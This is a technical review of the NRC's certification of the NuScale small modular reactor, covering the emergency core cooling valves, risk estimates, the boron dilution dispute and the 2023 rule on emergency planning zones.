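The decision also contained a more general instruction for the staff to use risk-informed principles where "strict, prescriptive application of deterministic criteria" was unnecessary for adequate protection. In *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC Small*, Bergman (2021) complained on NuScale's behalf that the staff had applied this instruction only to the block valve. Bergman also asked the NRC to define a "credible" event, because the staff had made NuScale analyse events expected less than once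 in a million reactor-years.

The easiest defense of the decision is that even if a block valve fails, water still collects in the containment and returns to the core. The failure would start cooling early and violently, put a heavier load on the containment, and might damage some fuel. NuScale's August 2019 estimate of core damage frequency was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per module per year of operation, less than 1/300,000 of the NRC's benchmark. It estimated the frequency of a large release of radioactive material at 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

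However, analysts had to estimate those frequencies without an operating record for the valves. The single failure criterion is useful partly because it protects against mistakes in such estimates. Waiving it because the estimated risk is low gives up that protection for a new part, whose failure rate is especially uncertain.

The decision also left the valve's status unclear. The staff called the block valve an active component in their accident analysis chapter, but the NRC's containment chapter states that its failure "was considered a passive failure" and left out of the calculations. The staff then found that the ECCS met the single failure requirements as the Commission had interpreted them, so NuScale needed no exemption and did not have to meet the § 50.12 test, which includes showing special circumstances. Reviewers of a design's regulatory relief should therefore look for favourable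 interpretations as well as listed exemptions.

### What the tests changed

The Commission decided before NuScale had finished testing the valves. In August 2019 the ACRS said the test programme was under way and was needed to provide confidence that the valves would work. NRC staff watched some of the tests at Target Rock, a valve facility in New York.

The tests led to design changes. Rad (2020), in *Remaining Closure Items for the Emergency Core Cooling System Valve Failure Mode*, reported that NuScale had changed the range of pressures at which the block valve closes and releases, and had moved and resized orifices, the small openings that control flow within the valve assembly. NuScale revised its accident analyses to match the new pressure settings, and later tests of the modified valves succeeded.

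NuScale also tested the opposite failure, with the block valve jammed shut. Once the pressures in the reactor vessel and containment were nearly equal, the main valve's spring opened it anyway. NuScale calculated that the core would not be damaged in the meantime. This is good evidence that a stuck block valve delays cooling without preventing it, but it does not address the failure to close that NuScale and the staff disagreed about.

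These were demonstration tests, meant to show that the design can work. Before the valves enter service, NuScale must still run qualification tests to show that they will keep working after long periods in a plant. The water in a valve's control lines contains boric acid and may sit still for months or years before an accident. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), ACRS wanted the qualification tests to cover deposits and fouling in hot, radioactive conditions. The NRC also requires tests of the complete ECCS on the first module before it operates.

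Once a plant is running, its owner will need to check the valves regularly. NuScale planned to request an alternative to the standard code's requirements for testing the block valve in service, including those for exercising it. A future reviewer should look closely at that alternative, because the valve has no operating record to compensate for weaker tests.

### How valve failures affect the risk estimate

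The ACRS examined both the valves and the PRA in *NuScale Areas of Focus*, a letter of 1 June 2020. The committee called valve failures one of the most important contributors to NuScale's estimated risk. It accepted that the calculated figures met the safety goals by a wide margin, but concluded that the margin "cannot be substantiated at this time". Its reasons included a lack of reliability data for new components, such as the ECCS valves and the coiled steam generators, and an unresolved problem with boron dilution.

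A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the result can be. The ECCS works if at least one of the three vent valves and one of the two recirculation valves open. Suppose each valve has the same probability p of failing to open, and that the failures are independent. The probability that the whole system fails is then:

P = p² + p³ − p⁵

The p² term is the chance that both recirculation valves fail, and the p³ term is the chance that all three vent valves fail. Subtracting the small p⁵ term avoids double-counting the case in which all five valves fail. If p is one in 1,000, the system fails about once in a million demands.

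But the five valves share a design and a manufacturer, and the same kind of deposit could jam them all. This is a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it is to assume that a fraction β of valve failures affects all five valves together:

P ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]² + [(1 − β)p]³

The values of p and β below are illustrative and do not come from NuScale's PRA.

| Chance that one valve fails | System failure, all independent | System failure, 5% shared | System failure, 10% shared |
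|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

In the middle row, a shared fraction of 5 percent makes system failure about 50 times as likely. Adding more valves of the same type would barely help, because the shared failures would disable those too.

Suppose that a module needs its ECCS once in 1,000 years and has no backup. The estimated core damage frequency then ranges from 10⁻¹¹ per year at the top left of the table to about 10⁻⁶ at the bottom right, a factor of roughly 100,000. Even the highest figure is around 90 times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. On these assumptions, the claim that the design meets the benchmark is fairly robust, but a figure as precise as 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is not. The precise figure matters more if someone uses it to justify relaxing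 another protection.

Engineers would struggle to establish the failure rate by testing alone. To show with 95 percent confidence that a valve fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, they would need about 3,000 consecutive successes. Even then, tests on new, clean valves would reveal little about deposits that take years to form.

The ACRS wanted NuScale to vary the assumed valve failure rates more widely. If a PRA assumes that the valves almost never fail, the backup systems will look unimportant. One of these is the chemical and volume control system, which can pump water into the reactor. Under less optimistic assumptions, it might matter enough to deserve stricter treatment.

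In their 1 July reply, NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff agreed that the main purpose of a PRA at the certification stage was to find and reduce weaknesses in the design. They promised to reconsider the results after NuScale dealt with boron dilution. A company applying to build a plant would have to confirm the PRA's data and assumptions, including those about the valves.

This is a reasonable division of work, since some of the data cannot exist until the valves have been qualified. But it means the staff did not answer the committee's doubts about the valve failure rates before certification. On 29 July the ACRS nevertheless recommended certifying the design, and asked for the chance to review the valve qualification later. The NRC left some issues unresolved in the 2023 certification, but the valves were not among them. A future applicant can therefore use the approved valve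 design, but must still show that it is reliable.

### Fewer valves and slower leaks in the US460

The US460 has two vent valves instead of three, and still has two recirculation valves. Removing a vent valve means one fewer that could open by mistake, but it also removes a spare. If one valve of each type is still enough and p is one in 1,000, the chance of system failure doubles from one to two in a million when valves fail independently. With 5 percent shared failures, it rises only from 5.1 to 5.2 in 100,000, because common causes account for most of the risk.

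NuScale also added flow restrictors to the ECCS valves. According to the ACRS, these narrowed passages limit how fast the reactor's contents escape if a valve fails or opens by mistake, which reduces the pressure and heat the containment must withstand. A restrictor has no moving parts, so it slows the flow even if a block valve fails to close. But it also slows the flow when the valves open as intended, and the larger module produces about 56 percent more decay heat. The safety analysis therefore has to show that the valves can still pass enough steam and water to cool the core.

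## Checking for boron dilution and a return to power

When the ECCS valves open as intended, they start a cooling loop that also moves boron around the module. Boiling and condensation separate the boron from the water, even if no equipment fails. If water with too little boron then entered the core, the chain reaction could restart.

A NuScale module could return to power after shutdown in two ways. Late in a fuel cycle, a core with one control rod stuck outside it could slowly restart as it cools. NuScale obtained its exemption from GDC 27 for this case. Early in the cycle, water low in boron could rush into the core while operators refill the reactor vessel. NuScale, the NRC staff and the ACRS spent much of 2020 arguing about this faster event and left part of the dispute for a future applicant to resolve.

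### How cooling separates boron from water

Boiling leaves nearly all the boron in the core, so the steam condenses as almost pure water. It condenses on the containment wall and, if the decay heat removal system is running, on the steam generator tubes too. The condensate gathers in the containment and in the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around the central riser where water flows down before entering the core from below.

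As the borated water moves from the downcomer into the core, condensate replaces it. According to *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020), the boron concentration falls close to zero within several hours in the downcomer, the bottom of the vessel and the upper part of the water in the containment. Most of the boron ends up in the core and the lower riser.

While conditions stay steady, this does no harm, because the boron is next to the fuel. But the core holds only a small volume of water, and a much larger volume of diluted water sits beside it. The module as a whole has lost hardly any boron, so calculating the average concentration would not reveal the hazard. Operators could also easily miss it because, as the ACRS noted, they have no way to measure how boron is distributed in the module during such an event.

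The danger begins when boron in the downcomer falls below the critical concentration, the level at which the chain reaction would just sustain itself if that water filled the core. Ordinary pressurised-water reactors can have a similar problem, and the NRC's Generic Safety Issue 185 covers cases where unborated water restarts the chain reaction after a small leak.

### An illustrative dilution calculation

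A simple calculation shows how quickly the downcomer could lose its boron. Suppose the core gives off a steady 1.6 megawatts of decay heat, which is 1 percent of the US600 module's full power. Lu reported that the pressure falls to around atmospheric soon after the ECCS starts. At that pressure, boiling a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so the core produces steam at this rate:

w = 1.6 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 0.71 kg per second

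Now suppose that all the condensate flows into a well-mixed volume containing M = 10,000 kg of borated water, and that the same amount flows out towards the core. If the starting concentration is C₀, the concentration after t seconds is:

C = C₀ · exp(−wt/M)

| Hours after the ECCS starts | Share of the original boron left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 7 | 17% |
| 12 | 5% |

The 10-tonne volume is an assumption, not a NuScale figure. Decay heat starts above 1 percent and later falls below it, and real water does not mix perfectly. Even so, the 2.7-hour halving time in this example is similar in scale to the ACRS's estimate that the downcomer would fall below the critical concentration "within a few hours" in some accidents.

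### The slow return to power

GDC 27 requires a reactor's control systems to be capable of "reliably controlling reactivity changes" after an accident, with an allowance for stuck rods. Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is above or below the point at which it sustains itself. In September 2016, the NRC staff told NuScale that they took this to mean that the reactor must reach a safe, stable and subcritical state, in which the chain reaction dies away. NuScale could not show that its safety-related equipment would always keep the module in that state.

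The difficulty arises because the passive systems cool the core so well. Colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which makes fission more likely. Near the end of a fuel cycle, the coolant contains little or no boron to counteract this. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, also decays over the first day or two. If the most effective control rod assembly is stuck outside the core, the other 15 may not be enough to keep the reactor shut down.

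NuScale told the ACRS that assuming a stuck rod penalised its design unusually heavily. One control rod assembly is 1/16 of the total in its small core, compared with 1/53 in Westinghouse's AP1000. The arithmetic is right, but having fewer rods does not make each one less likely to stick.

To find how much power the core would produce, NuScale plotted two curves. One showed the average water temperature that passive cooling would maintain at each power level. The other showed the power at which the core would be exactly critical at each temperature, meaning the chain reaction just sustains itself. The core settles at the power and temperature where the curves cross. If power rises above that point, the water warms and weakens the chain reaction, so the return to power limits itself.

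With the reactor pool at 65°F (18°C), the coldest allowed, the curves crossed at about 1 percent of full power. NuScale then added a margin for errors in its model of the core, which raised the result to 1.8 percent, or 2.9 megawatts. It also doubled the heat coming from the fuel to allow for a brief overshoot. NuScale found that the doubled heat would still have to more than quadruple before a film of steam prevented proper cooling. The NRC staff's own calculation gave about 1 percent with no overshoot.

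In a paper to the Commission known as SECY-18-0099, Doane (2018), in *NuScale Power Exemption Request from 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A*, informed the commissioners of the request. The staff proposed three tests:

1. The return to power must not damage the metal cladding around the fuel.
2. Nobody should expect the event to happen during a module's lifetime.
3. The added risk from a plant with several modules must not seriously reduce the margin to the NRC's goals for core damage and large releases.

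The NRC found that NuScale passed all three. NuScale estimated the chance of a return to power at below one in a million per reactor-year, while the staff's threshold for an event expected in a module's lifetime was one in 100. The estimate combined the chances that a rod sticks, that the system for adding boron fails, and that the core is at a vulnerable point in its cycle.

The decision also depended on how broadly the staff stated the purpose of GDC 27. A 1994 staff paper had treated a safe, stable condition as one in which the reactor is subcritical. For NuScale, the staff decided that the purpose was to keep the core cool and stable, and that subcriticality was only the usual way to do that. The criterion that replaced GDC 27 for this design still requires the control rods to hold a cold core subcritical when all of them are inserted.

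This exemption seems reasonable because the event is slow and self-limiting, and two sets of calculations gave similar answers. The ACRS agreed that the risk was negligible, but all its members thought the exemption should not become a precedent. Some would have preferred NuScale to strengthen the safety-grade equipment instead.

The committee also pointed out that operators would have 24 to 48 hours to end the event. They could free the stuck rod, inject boron through the chemical and volume control system (CVCS), or flood the containment with borated pool water. The last two actions are sensible late in the cycle, when there is little boron to redistribute, but early in the cycle they could push diluted water into the core.

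### Holes in the riser

NuScale recognized the dilution problem late. Reactor developers usually rank the physical phenomena that their models and tests need to cover, and NuScale did so in 2008 and 2015. Lu, a reactor systems specialist on the NRC staff, argued that NuScale had not identified boron dilution through this process until the framework of the design and analyses was in place. The company recorded the problem in an internal condition report on 27 February 2020, more than three years after applying for certification and after ACRS meetings had drawn attention to the downcomer.

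On 1 June 2020 the ACRS wrote that it could not finally judge whether the design was safe while this problem remained open. It feared that diluted water could cause a reactivity insertion accident (a sudden surge in the chain reaction) and damage the core. A month later, the NRC staff replied in writing on this point that they acknowledged the committee's viewpoint.

By then NuScale had changed the design, altering the conditions that trigger the ECCS and adding holes to the riser wall about 0.6 metres below the lowest water level it calculated for accidents without a large loss of coolant. In those accidents the water can fall below the top of the riser, which interrupts normal circulation. Condensate from the steam generators then dilutes the boron in the downcomer. The holes let borated water pass from the riser into the downcomer and replace some of the lost boron.

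NuScale calculated that this would keep the downcomer above the critical concentration for 72 hours, except near the end of the cycle, when the slow return to power already set the limit. The margin was smallest about two hours into an accident at the start of a cycle. The NRC staff found that NuScale had not tested its water-level prediction method against representative data. They repeated the calculation with other methods, got similar results for cases without leaks, and accepted NuScale's method for this use only.

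The staff also analysed small leaks. They found that with one combination of a cold pool, a small break and unfavourable valve tolerances, the water could drop below the holes before the ECCS opened. They accepted the design anyway, because the core would stay shut down if no rod stuck. This was a modest use of discretion, but it meant dropping their normal requirement to assume a stuck rod.

The holes solve the problem only until the ECCS starts. Once its valves open, so much water moves into the containment that the level in the riser drops below the holes. The downcomer then loses its boron much as in the illustrative calculation.

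### Three ways to refill the reactor

At a meeting on 3 June, the ACRS asked what would happen when operators tried to return the module to normal. They would want to refill the reactor vessel, and the design has several ways to do this. Lu and colleagues made preliminary calculations for three of them.

Operators could spray cold water into the pressuriser. The spray condenses steam and lowers the pressure, which draws diluted water up into the core. In the staff's calculation, water from the downcomer replaced all the water in the core in less than a minute.

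They could instead pump water into the bottom of the containment at 100 gallons (about 380 litres) a minute. This raises the water level outside the reactor vessel and pushes diluted water in through the recirculation valves before the new borated water arrives. A hand calculation suggested that the diluted water would fill the core in about 15 minutes.

The third option was to inject water straight into the riser through the CVCS. Cold water collapses the steam bubbles there, so the contents of the riser shrink and diluted water moves up from below. If the CVCS had been diluting the coolant before the accident, its pipe would also contain fresh water.

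For the spray and the containment flooding, Lu estimated that the diluted water would add about $21 of reactivity. One dollar is the reactivity needed to go from a chain reaction that just sustains itself to one that no longer depends on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Beyond that point, power can rise far too quickly for operators to react. With all the rods inserted, the core starts well below critical, so some of the added reactivity only makes up that difference. Lu concluded that $21 was still more than enough to restart the reactor and that the spray case would probably destroy the fuel.

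These were, as Lu said, early scoping results. They assumed a large break in a CVCS line and an injection one hour after the ECCS started. A $21 swing also requires water with very little boron to displace the borated water from most of the core without much mixing. If the two mix thoroughly on the way in, the surge is smaller and slower.

### How well the boron mixes

Lu doubted that the core would stay shut down even if nobody injected anything. NuScale relied on boron moving freely between the core and the riser above it. In one sensitivity calculation, Lu assumed that borated water from the riser replaced 95 percent of the water that boiled away in the core. The core then became critical after about nine hours with one control rod stuck, or 20 hours with every rod inserted.

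Some boron also leaves with the steam. Lu objected that NuScale's formula for this loss came from experiments with a much higher flow, and that two other sets of data gave losses about twice as large.

The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* answered these points. Tests at VEERA, a Finnish facility, had shown that boron spreads evenly above the height at which water begins to boil. Data from NuScale's test facility suggested that bubbles would also mix the water in the core with the water in the riser. Lu had complained that VEERA's fuel bundle was 12 feet tall with very little water above it, whereas NuScale's core is 6 feet tall with 10 feet of water above. The supervisor replied that NuScale had used the VEERA tests only to show mixing, and had calculated the height of the boiling region separately.

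As for the boron lost in steam, the supervisor argued that the two higher data sets described equilibrium conditions the module would not reach. NuScale had also assumed that boron in the downcomer and the bottom of the vessel, about 30 percent of the total, would never return to the core. According to the NRC, that amount was roughly five times what the steam would carry away in 72 hours.

The staff had the stronger case on this part of the dispute. They had test data on mixing, and NuScale left a large amount of boron out of its calculation, which gives some protection against errors in the rest of it. Lu assumed the 95 percent figure rather than measuring it, but it shows how much the result depends on good mixing.

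### What each side assumed about operators

Lu set out these objections on 6 July 2020 to support a formal non-concurrence, which is how an NRC employee declines to approve an agency document. The paper included an estimate of core damage frequency:

CDF = (frequency of ECCS operation) × (share of the cycle with enough boron to matter) × (chance of operator error)

Lu put the first factor at one in 1,000 per year or more, based on a break in a CVCS discharge line, and the second factor at one-third. Lu estimated a chance of between one in 1,000 and one in 100 that operators would start an injection system at the wrong time, and assumed that core damage was certain once this happened.

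Lu gave the resulting range as 0.33 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.33 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The listed factors produce the lower figure, but their upper values multiply to only 0.33 × 10⁻⁵. The published upper figure would require either ten times as many ECCS actuations or an error rate of one in ten.

| Estimate | Core damage frequency per module per year | Share of the NRC's 10⁻⁴ benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale, August 2019 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1/330,000 |
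| Lu, lower end | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1/300 |
| Lu, upper end from the listed factors | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1/30 |
| Lu, upper end as published | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1/3 |

Even Lu's highest figure meets the NRC's benchmark, but the lowest is about 1,100 times NuScale's total, which did not include boron dilution. For dilution to add no more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to that total, the combined chance that operators inject at the wrong time and that this damages the core would have to be at most about one in a million for each vulnerable event. Few analysts would assume operators are that reliable, so NuScale's total could stay that low only if mixing made damage very unlikely.

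The supervisor disagreed with Lu about what the operators would do. The CVCS shuts itself off automatically when the water level drops, and restarting it takes several deliberate steps, as does starting the containment flooding system. Future procedures would not tell operators to inject water when this was unsafe, so an operator who injected it anyway would be making a series of mistakes. In the supervisor's view, the event therefore did not belong in the design-basis accident analyses, which assume a single failure.

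The supervisor relied on a separate study by the NRC's research office for the question of risk. It had looked at the three types of injection and found that a sudden surge from riser injection was possible, but only if four things happened together:

- a small leak occurred
- the control rods failed to insert and operators could not insert them by other means
- the ECCS valves failed, but operators still managed to lower the pressure
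- operators injected water into the riser much faster than the usual 22 gallons a minute.

The researchers expected water to circulate within the module and reduce the difference in boron concentration. They also thought that inserting the rods even partway would probably prevent the most violent kind of surge.

This is a much less likely accident than the one Lu described, in which the rods went in and the ECCS worked. The disagreement was therefore about physics as much as human error. Injecting the water at the wrong time may not matter much if it mixes as the researchers expected, but if a large unmixed volume remains, an ordinary leak followed by a mistaken attempt at recovery could be enough to return the reactor to power. The supervisor's account covers the riser injection at length but gives no alternative to Lu's $21 estimate for the spray or the containment flooding.

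Lu and the supervisor also disagreed about the GDC 27 exemption. Lu pointed out that it allows a return to power only with a rod stuck, not with all rods inserted. The supervisor replied that this limit applies to design-basis events, and that a recovery involving several operator errors is not a design-basis event.

### The final safety finding and the committee's objections

The ACRS recommended certification on 29 July and asked to later review a strategy for recovering from boron dilution. It thought NuScale needed a stronger technical basis for the claim that operators could recover safely.

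The committee's letter also showed how easily different parts of the review could each miss the hazard. The staff left recovery out of the accident analyses because it involved operator action. The PRA should have covered it, but the committee found that NuScale's model did not identify the relevant starting events, sequences or mistakes. The staff had concluded that no core damage would occur and that NuScale did not need to add them, but the committee did not completely agree. The staff's human factors review also excluded errors of commission (harmful actions that operators take by mistake), partly because NuScale expected procedures and supervision to prevent them, although a future plant owner would write those procedures.

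NuScale's PRA identified two human actions, starting CVCS injection and flooding the containment, as important to risk. It counted them as ways to save the core when other cooling failed. The ACRS noted that they might also matter in dilution accidents. An operator would therefore need to know when each action helps and when it is dangerous, without being able to measure where the boron is.

In the final safety evaluation, the NRC staff found that the module would reach a safe, stable condition and stay there for 72 hours without operator action. They placed recovery after that point outside the scope of the certification. NuScale does warn in its application that anyone ending passive cooling "must" account for the boron, but leaves the operating procedures to the company that builds the plant.

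The staff's finding supports the claim that the module can stay safe for three days without intervention. It does not show that operators can then refill the vessel safely, or that they would wait that long before trying.

In October, ACRS member Jose March-Leuba set out what remained to be done. March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, argued that the staff needed to follow the recovery all the way to the end, when water again covers the top of the riser and natural circulation resumes. This flow could sweep any remaining diluted water into the core quickly. March-Leuba described three cases that, as far as the memo's author knew, nobody had fully analysed:

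- Flooding the containment restarts the core. Steam bubbles raise the water level until it spills over the riser, and the renewed circulation brings in diluted water faster.
- Flooding the containment leaves the core shut down, but traps diluted water high in the downcomer until circulation resumes.
- Operators inject borated water only into the riser. Some of it reaches the bottom of the downcomer, but diluted water stays around the steam generators.

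The first of these started from the staff's conclusion that flooding could cause a return to power. In all three, the module's normal circulation would deliver the diluted water.

March-Leuba thought this work could reasonably wait until the rest of the plant had been designed, but that the NRC should not issue a combined licence, which lets a company build and operate a plant, until it had thoroughly reviewed the risk. That timing seems right, since the risk depends on pumps, flow rates and procedures that did not yet exist.

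In a letter of 4 November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2020) disagreed with the staff's response to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron. It asked for no further reply and planned to return to the matter if a company applied to build the design.

The NRC did not include boron dilution among the issues it left open in the 2023 certification, which makes the riser holes and the 72-hour analysis harder to challenge later. But the supervisor confirmed that the NRC had made no finding on NuScale's guidelines for the recovery procedures. A company that wants to build a US600 should therefore plan to produce a full recovery analysis.

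### Adding boron in the US460

Lu had suggested adding a passive system that would supply boron during an accident. The NRC supervisor considered this unnecessary for the US600 and said the agency should not choose design changes for an applicant. NuScale nevertheless adopted the same basic idea for the US460.

The later module stores solid boron oxide inside the containment. When the ECCS operates, condensate runs over the oxide, dissolves some of it and carries the boron towards the reactor vessel. The riser also has extra holes lower down, so borated water can still reach the downcomer after the ECCS has lowered the water level. Both features work without a pump or an operator.

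The extra boron directly addresses the slow return to power. Near the end of a cycle, the US600 has almost no boron in its coolant, while the US460 adds boron as the core cools. If it adds enough to keep the core subcritical with a control rod stuck, NuScale no longer needs to argue that a low level of power is tolerable.

It should also help with fast dilution, as a small change to the earlier equation shows. If the water entering the mixed volume has a boron concentration Cᵢ instead of zero, then:

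C = Cᵢ + (C₀ − Cᵢ) · exp(−wt/M)

The concentration now falls towards Cᵢ rather than zero. If Cᵢ is above the critical concentration, the volume never becomes dangerous, however long the condensate flows. A reviewer therefore needs good evidence that the oxide dissolves quickly enough and lasts long enough, and that the boron reaches the places where diluted water would collect.

Steam that condenses on the steam generator tubes falls into the downcomer without passing over the boron oxide in the containment, so the downcomer depends on flow through the riser holes for its boron. Dilution could also be faster in the larger US460 module. At 1 percent of full power, it would boil about 1.1 kg of water a second, and a 10-tonne volume fed with pure condensate would lose half its boron in 1.7 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the smaller module.

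The new features address Lu's main design criticism much better than a promise of careful procedures would. They make a harmful mixture less likely to form, which makes an operator's mistake less dangerous. March-Leuba's analysis is still needed, because operators must eventually refill the vessel and restart circulation. A US460 owner would need to show that no large pocket of diluted water remains at that point. A US600 owner would have to show the same without the extra boron, or ask the NRC for permission to add it.

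## The 2023 rule on emergency planning zones and the objections to it

Emergency planning prepares for the case in which the protections inside the plant fail and radioactive material escapes. Around a large US reactor, the planning zone covers more than 300 square miles. In 2023, the NRC gave applicants for small modular reactors and some other designs a way to justify a smaller zone, which can be as small as the plant site.

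An emergency planning zone (EPZ) is an area around a nuclear plant where the authorities plan protective action in advance. Large reactors have two. In the plume exposure zone, which has a radius of about 10 miles, the authorities plan to evacuate or shelter people who might breathe in radioactive material or be close to it as it passes. In the ingestion zone, which has a radius of about 50 miles, they plan to keep contaminated food and water from the public. The dispute over small reactors is mainly about the plume exposure zone.

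### Where the 10-mile zone came from

In 1978, a task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published NUREG-0396, a report on how state and local governments should plan for reactor accidents. According to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the task force considered basing the emergency planning zone on risk, cost-effectiveness or the consequences of a range of accidents, and chose consequences. Emergency plans were meant to reduce people's doses in any accident that could expose them to more than the EPA's Protective Action Guides, the projected doses at which the EPA advises authorities to act.

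According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule*, the task force calculated how likely various doses were at each distance from the reactor and how much different protective actions would help. It used accident scenarios from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early PRA of US commercial reactors. In that study, a major release could begin from less than an hour to several hours after the accident started. Officials might therefore have no time to plan a response during an accident, so the task force wanted them to plan one beforehand.

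The NRC endorsed this approach in October 1979, seven months after the Three Mile Island accident, and wrote the two distances into its rules in 1980. It allowed case-by-case zones for gas-cooled reactors and for any reactor below 250 MWt. Three small plants received 5-mile zones: Fort St. Vrain (842 MWt), Big Rock Point (240 MWt) and La Crosse (165 MWt).

So the 10-mile distance was based partly on risk analysis from the start, and the NRC had accepted smaller zones long before NuScale applied. But until the 2023 rule, it had never licensed a commercial power plant whose zone ended at the site boundary.

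### What a zone requires of a plant and its neighbours

A large plant's emergency plan must meet 16 planning standards. The operator must be able to classify an emergency, warn the authorities, estimate doses and recommend protective action. State and local governments decide what action to take and carry it out. If the operator declares a General Emergency, the highest of the NRC's emergency classes, protective action in the zone starts promptly, without waiting for anyone to measure a release.

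This takes a lot of preparation. Most plants warn the public with fixed sirens, backed up by crews who travel set routes. Phone and broadcast alerts can now do some of the same work. The operator must also estimate how long evacuating different parts of the zone would take, and officials use these estimates to choose between evacuation and sheltering.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the state and local plans, and the NRC relies on FEMA's findings when deciding whether to license a plant. The NRC can also shut down an operating reactor if it loses confidence that people nearby would be protected. *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020), an article on the site of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International, notes that each plant must hold an offsite drill at least every two years.

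The radius of the zone greatly affects the amount of planning work, because area grows with the square of the radius. A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, one with a 5-mile radius 79, and one with a 2-mile radius 13. Reducing the radius from 10 miles to 2 removes 96 percent of the area from the zone, including any towns, schools and hospitals there.

### How an applicant sizes a zone under the 2023 rule

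In 2015 the Commission approved work on a rule for small reactors and told the staff to use exemptions for any applications that came before the rule. The NRC proposed the rule in May 2020 and received 2,212 submissions, of which 2,087 were form letters. The final rule took effect on 18 December 2023. Applicants can choose to follow either it or the older requirements.

The emergency planning requirements are in 10 CFR 50.160, and the test for the size of the zone is in § 50.33(g)(2). An applicant works through them roughly as follows:

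1. **Check that the facility qualifies.** The rule covers light-water reactors of up to 1,000 MWt per module, reactors of any size that use another coolant, and some new non-power facilities, such as plants that make medical isotopes. It excludes larger light-water reactors and research reactors that are already running.
2. **Choose the accidents.** These come from the plant's safety analysis, which the NRC reviews separately. For each one, the applicant needs its likelihood, its timing and its source term, meaning the amount and type of radioactive material released.
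3. **Calculate the dose at each distance.** The applicant uses local weather data to estimate how the material would spread, then finds the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours.
4. **Decide whether people there need a plan made in advance.** The NRC assumes that they do unless the applicant shows there would be enough time to assess the accident and respond to it.
5. **Draw the boundary.** If the zone extends beyond the site, its exact shape has to take account of population, terrain, roads and the borders between jurisdictions.
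6. **Write the emergency plan and demonstrate it.** The first exercise must take place within two years before the NRC issues an operating licence or, for a combined licence, before the scheduled loading of fuel.

Steps 3 and 4 contain the two parts of the test. The first sets the 1 rem threshold and requires the applicant to consider "accident likelihood and source term", how quickly the accident develops, and the weather. The dose includes radiation from outside the body and from material that people take in. One rem is about what the average US resident receives in 20 months from natural and medical sources. The second part defines the zone as the area where "predetermined, prompt protective measures are necessary".

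A place belongs in the zone only if it meets both parts of the test. Suppose an accident could give people a mile from the plant a dose of 3 rem, but the release would not begin for 20 hours. The dose is above the threshold, but the applicant could argue that officials would have time to decide what to do. If the NRC agreed, that place would be outside the zone. The rule does not say how much time is enough. As an example, the NRC cites its 1988 rule on low-power testing, for which it judged that 10 hours between the start of an accident and a major release was reasonable.

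This favours passive reactors, whose accidents usually develop slowly. It also means a zone can depend as much on a claim about timing as on one about dose.

### Which duties remain when the zone ends at the fence

An applicant may find that the zone fits inside the site boundary, or that the plant needs no zone at all. The NRC treats the two outcomes almost identically. In both cases, it does not require radiological plans for the surrounding area, but the plant must still have its own emergency plan.

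| Duty under the 2023 rule | Zone extends beyond the site | Zone within the site, or no zone |
|---|---|---|
| Classify emergencies, assess radiation and recommend protective action | Required | Required |
| Hold drills and exercises | Required, including the offsite response | Required, but outside agencies need not take part in radiological drills |
| Analyse hazards from neighbouring facilities | Required | Required |
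| Plan for contaminated food and water | Required | Required |
| Familiarise outside responders with the site | Required | Required |
| Submit state and local radiological plans | Required | Not required |
| Obtain FEMA findings on those plans | Required | Not required |
| Estimate evacuation times | Required | Not required |
| Describe a public warning system | Required | Not required |

The rule requires an analysis of neighbouring facilities because small reactors may be built beside the factories they supply. An accident at a chemical works, for example, could prevent reactor staff from carrying out their emergency plan. The applicant must identify such hazards and plan for them, which might mean arranging to warn the neighbour or protect its workers.

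The rule drops the 50-mile ingestion zone for food and water. The emergency plan must instead describe which federal, state or local bodies could test supplies and impose a quarantine or embargo.

The rule also lets operators decide how often to hold exercises. Each quarter, they must list performance objectives that show whether they can still carry out the emergency plan, and they keep these records for eight quarters so that the NRC can check them. The agency argues that this approach tests what staff can do, while the older rules focus on whether documents and facilities are in order.

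### What the savings estimate counts

The NRC expected the rule to save $7.98 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or $14.9 million at 3 percent. The savings arrive over many years, so a higher discount rate makes them worth less today. The total includes $5.62 million for the industry and $2.36 million for the NRC at 7 percent, or $10.7 million and $4.24 million at 3 percent.

Most of the estimated savings come from reduced paperwork. The NRC counted the exemption requests that companies would no longer write and its staff would no longer review, simpler emergency plans, and fewer requests to amend those plans later. It then subtracted the cost of the extra risk analysis an applicant needs to justify a smaller zone. If there were only six applicants and each was ten years late, the savings would fall to between $2.20 million and $5.82 million.

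The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2020), the proposed rule, gave a lower estimate of $5.89 million to $9.71 million. The staff explained the increase in *Final Rule* (Dorman, 2022), the paper that asked the Commission to approve the final version. They had added the cost of the extra risk analysis but stopped counting the cost of writing the rule, because the agency had already spent that money.

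The industry's and the NRC's shares make up the entire estimate, so it leaves out state and local governments, which might save money on planning, and people who might be worse protected in an accident. The estimate is good evidence that a rule is cheaper than a series of exemptions, but it doesn't help much in judging whether smaller zones are worth the added risk.

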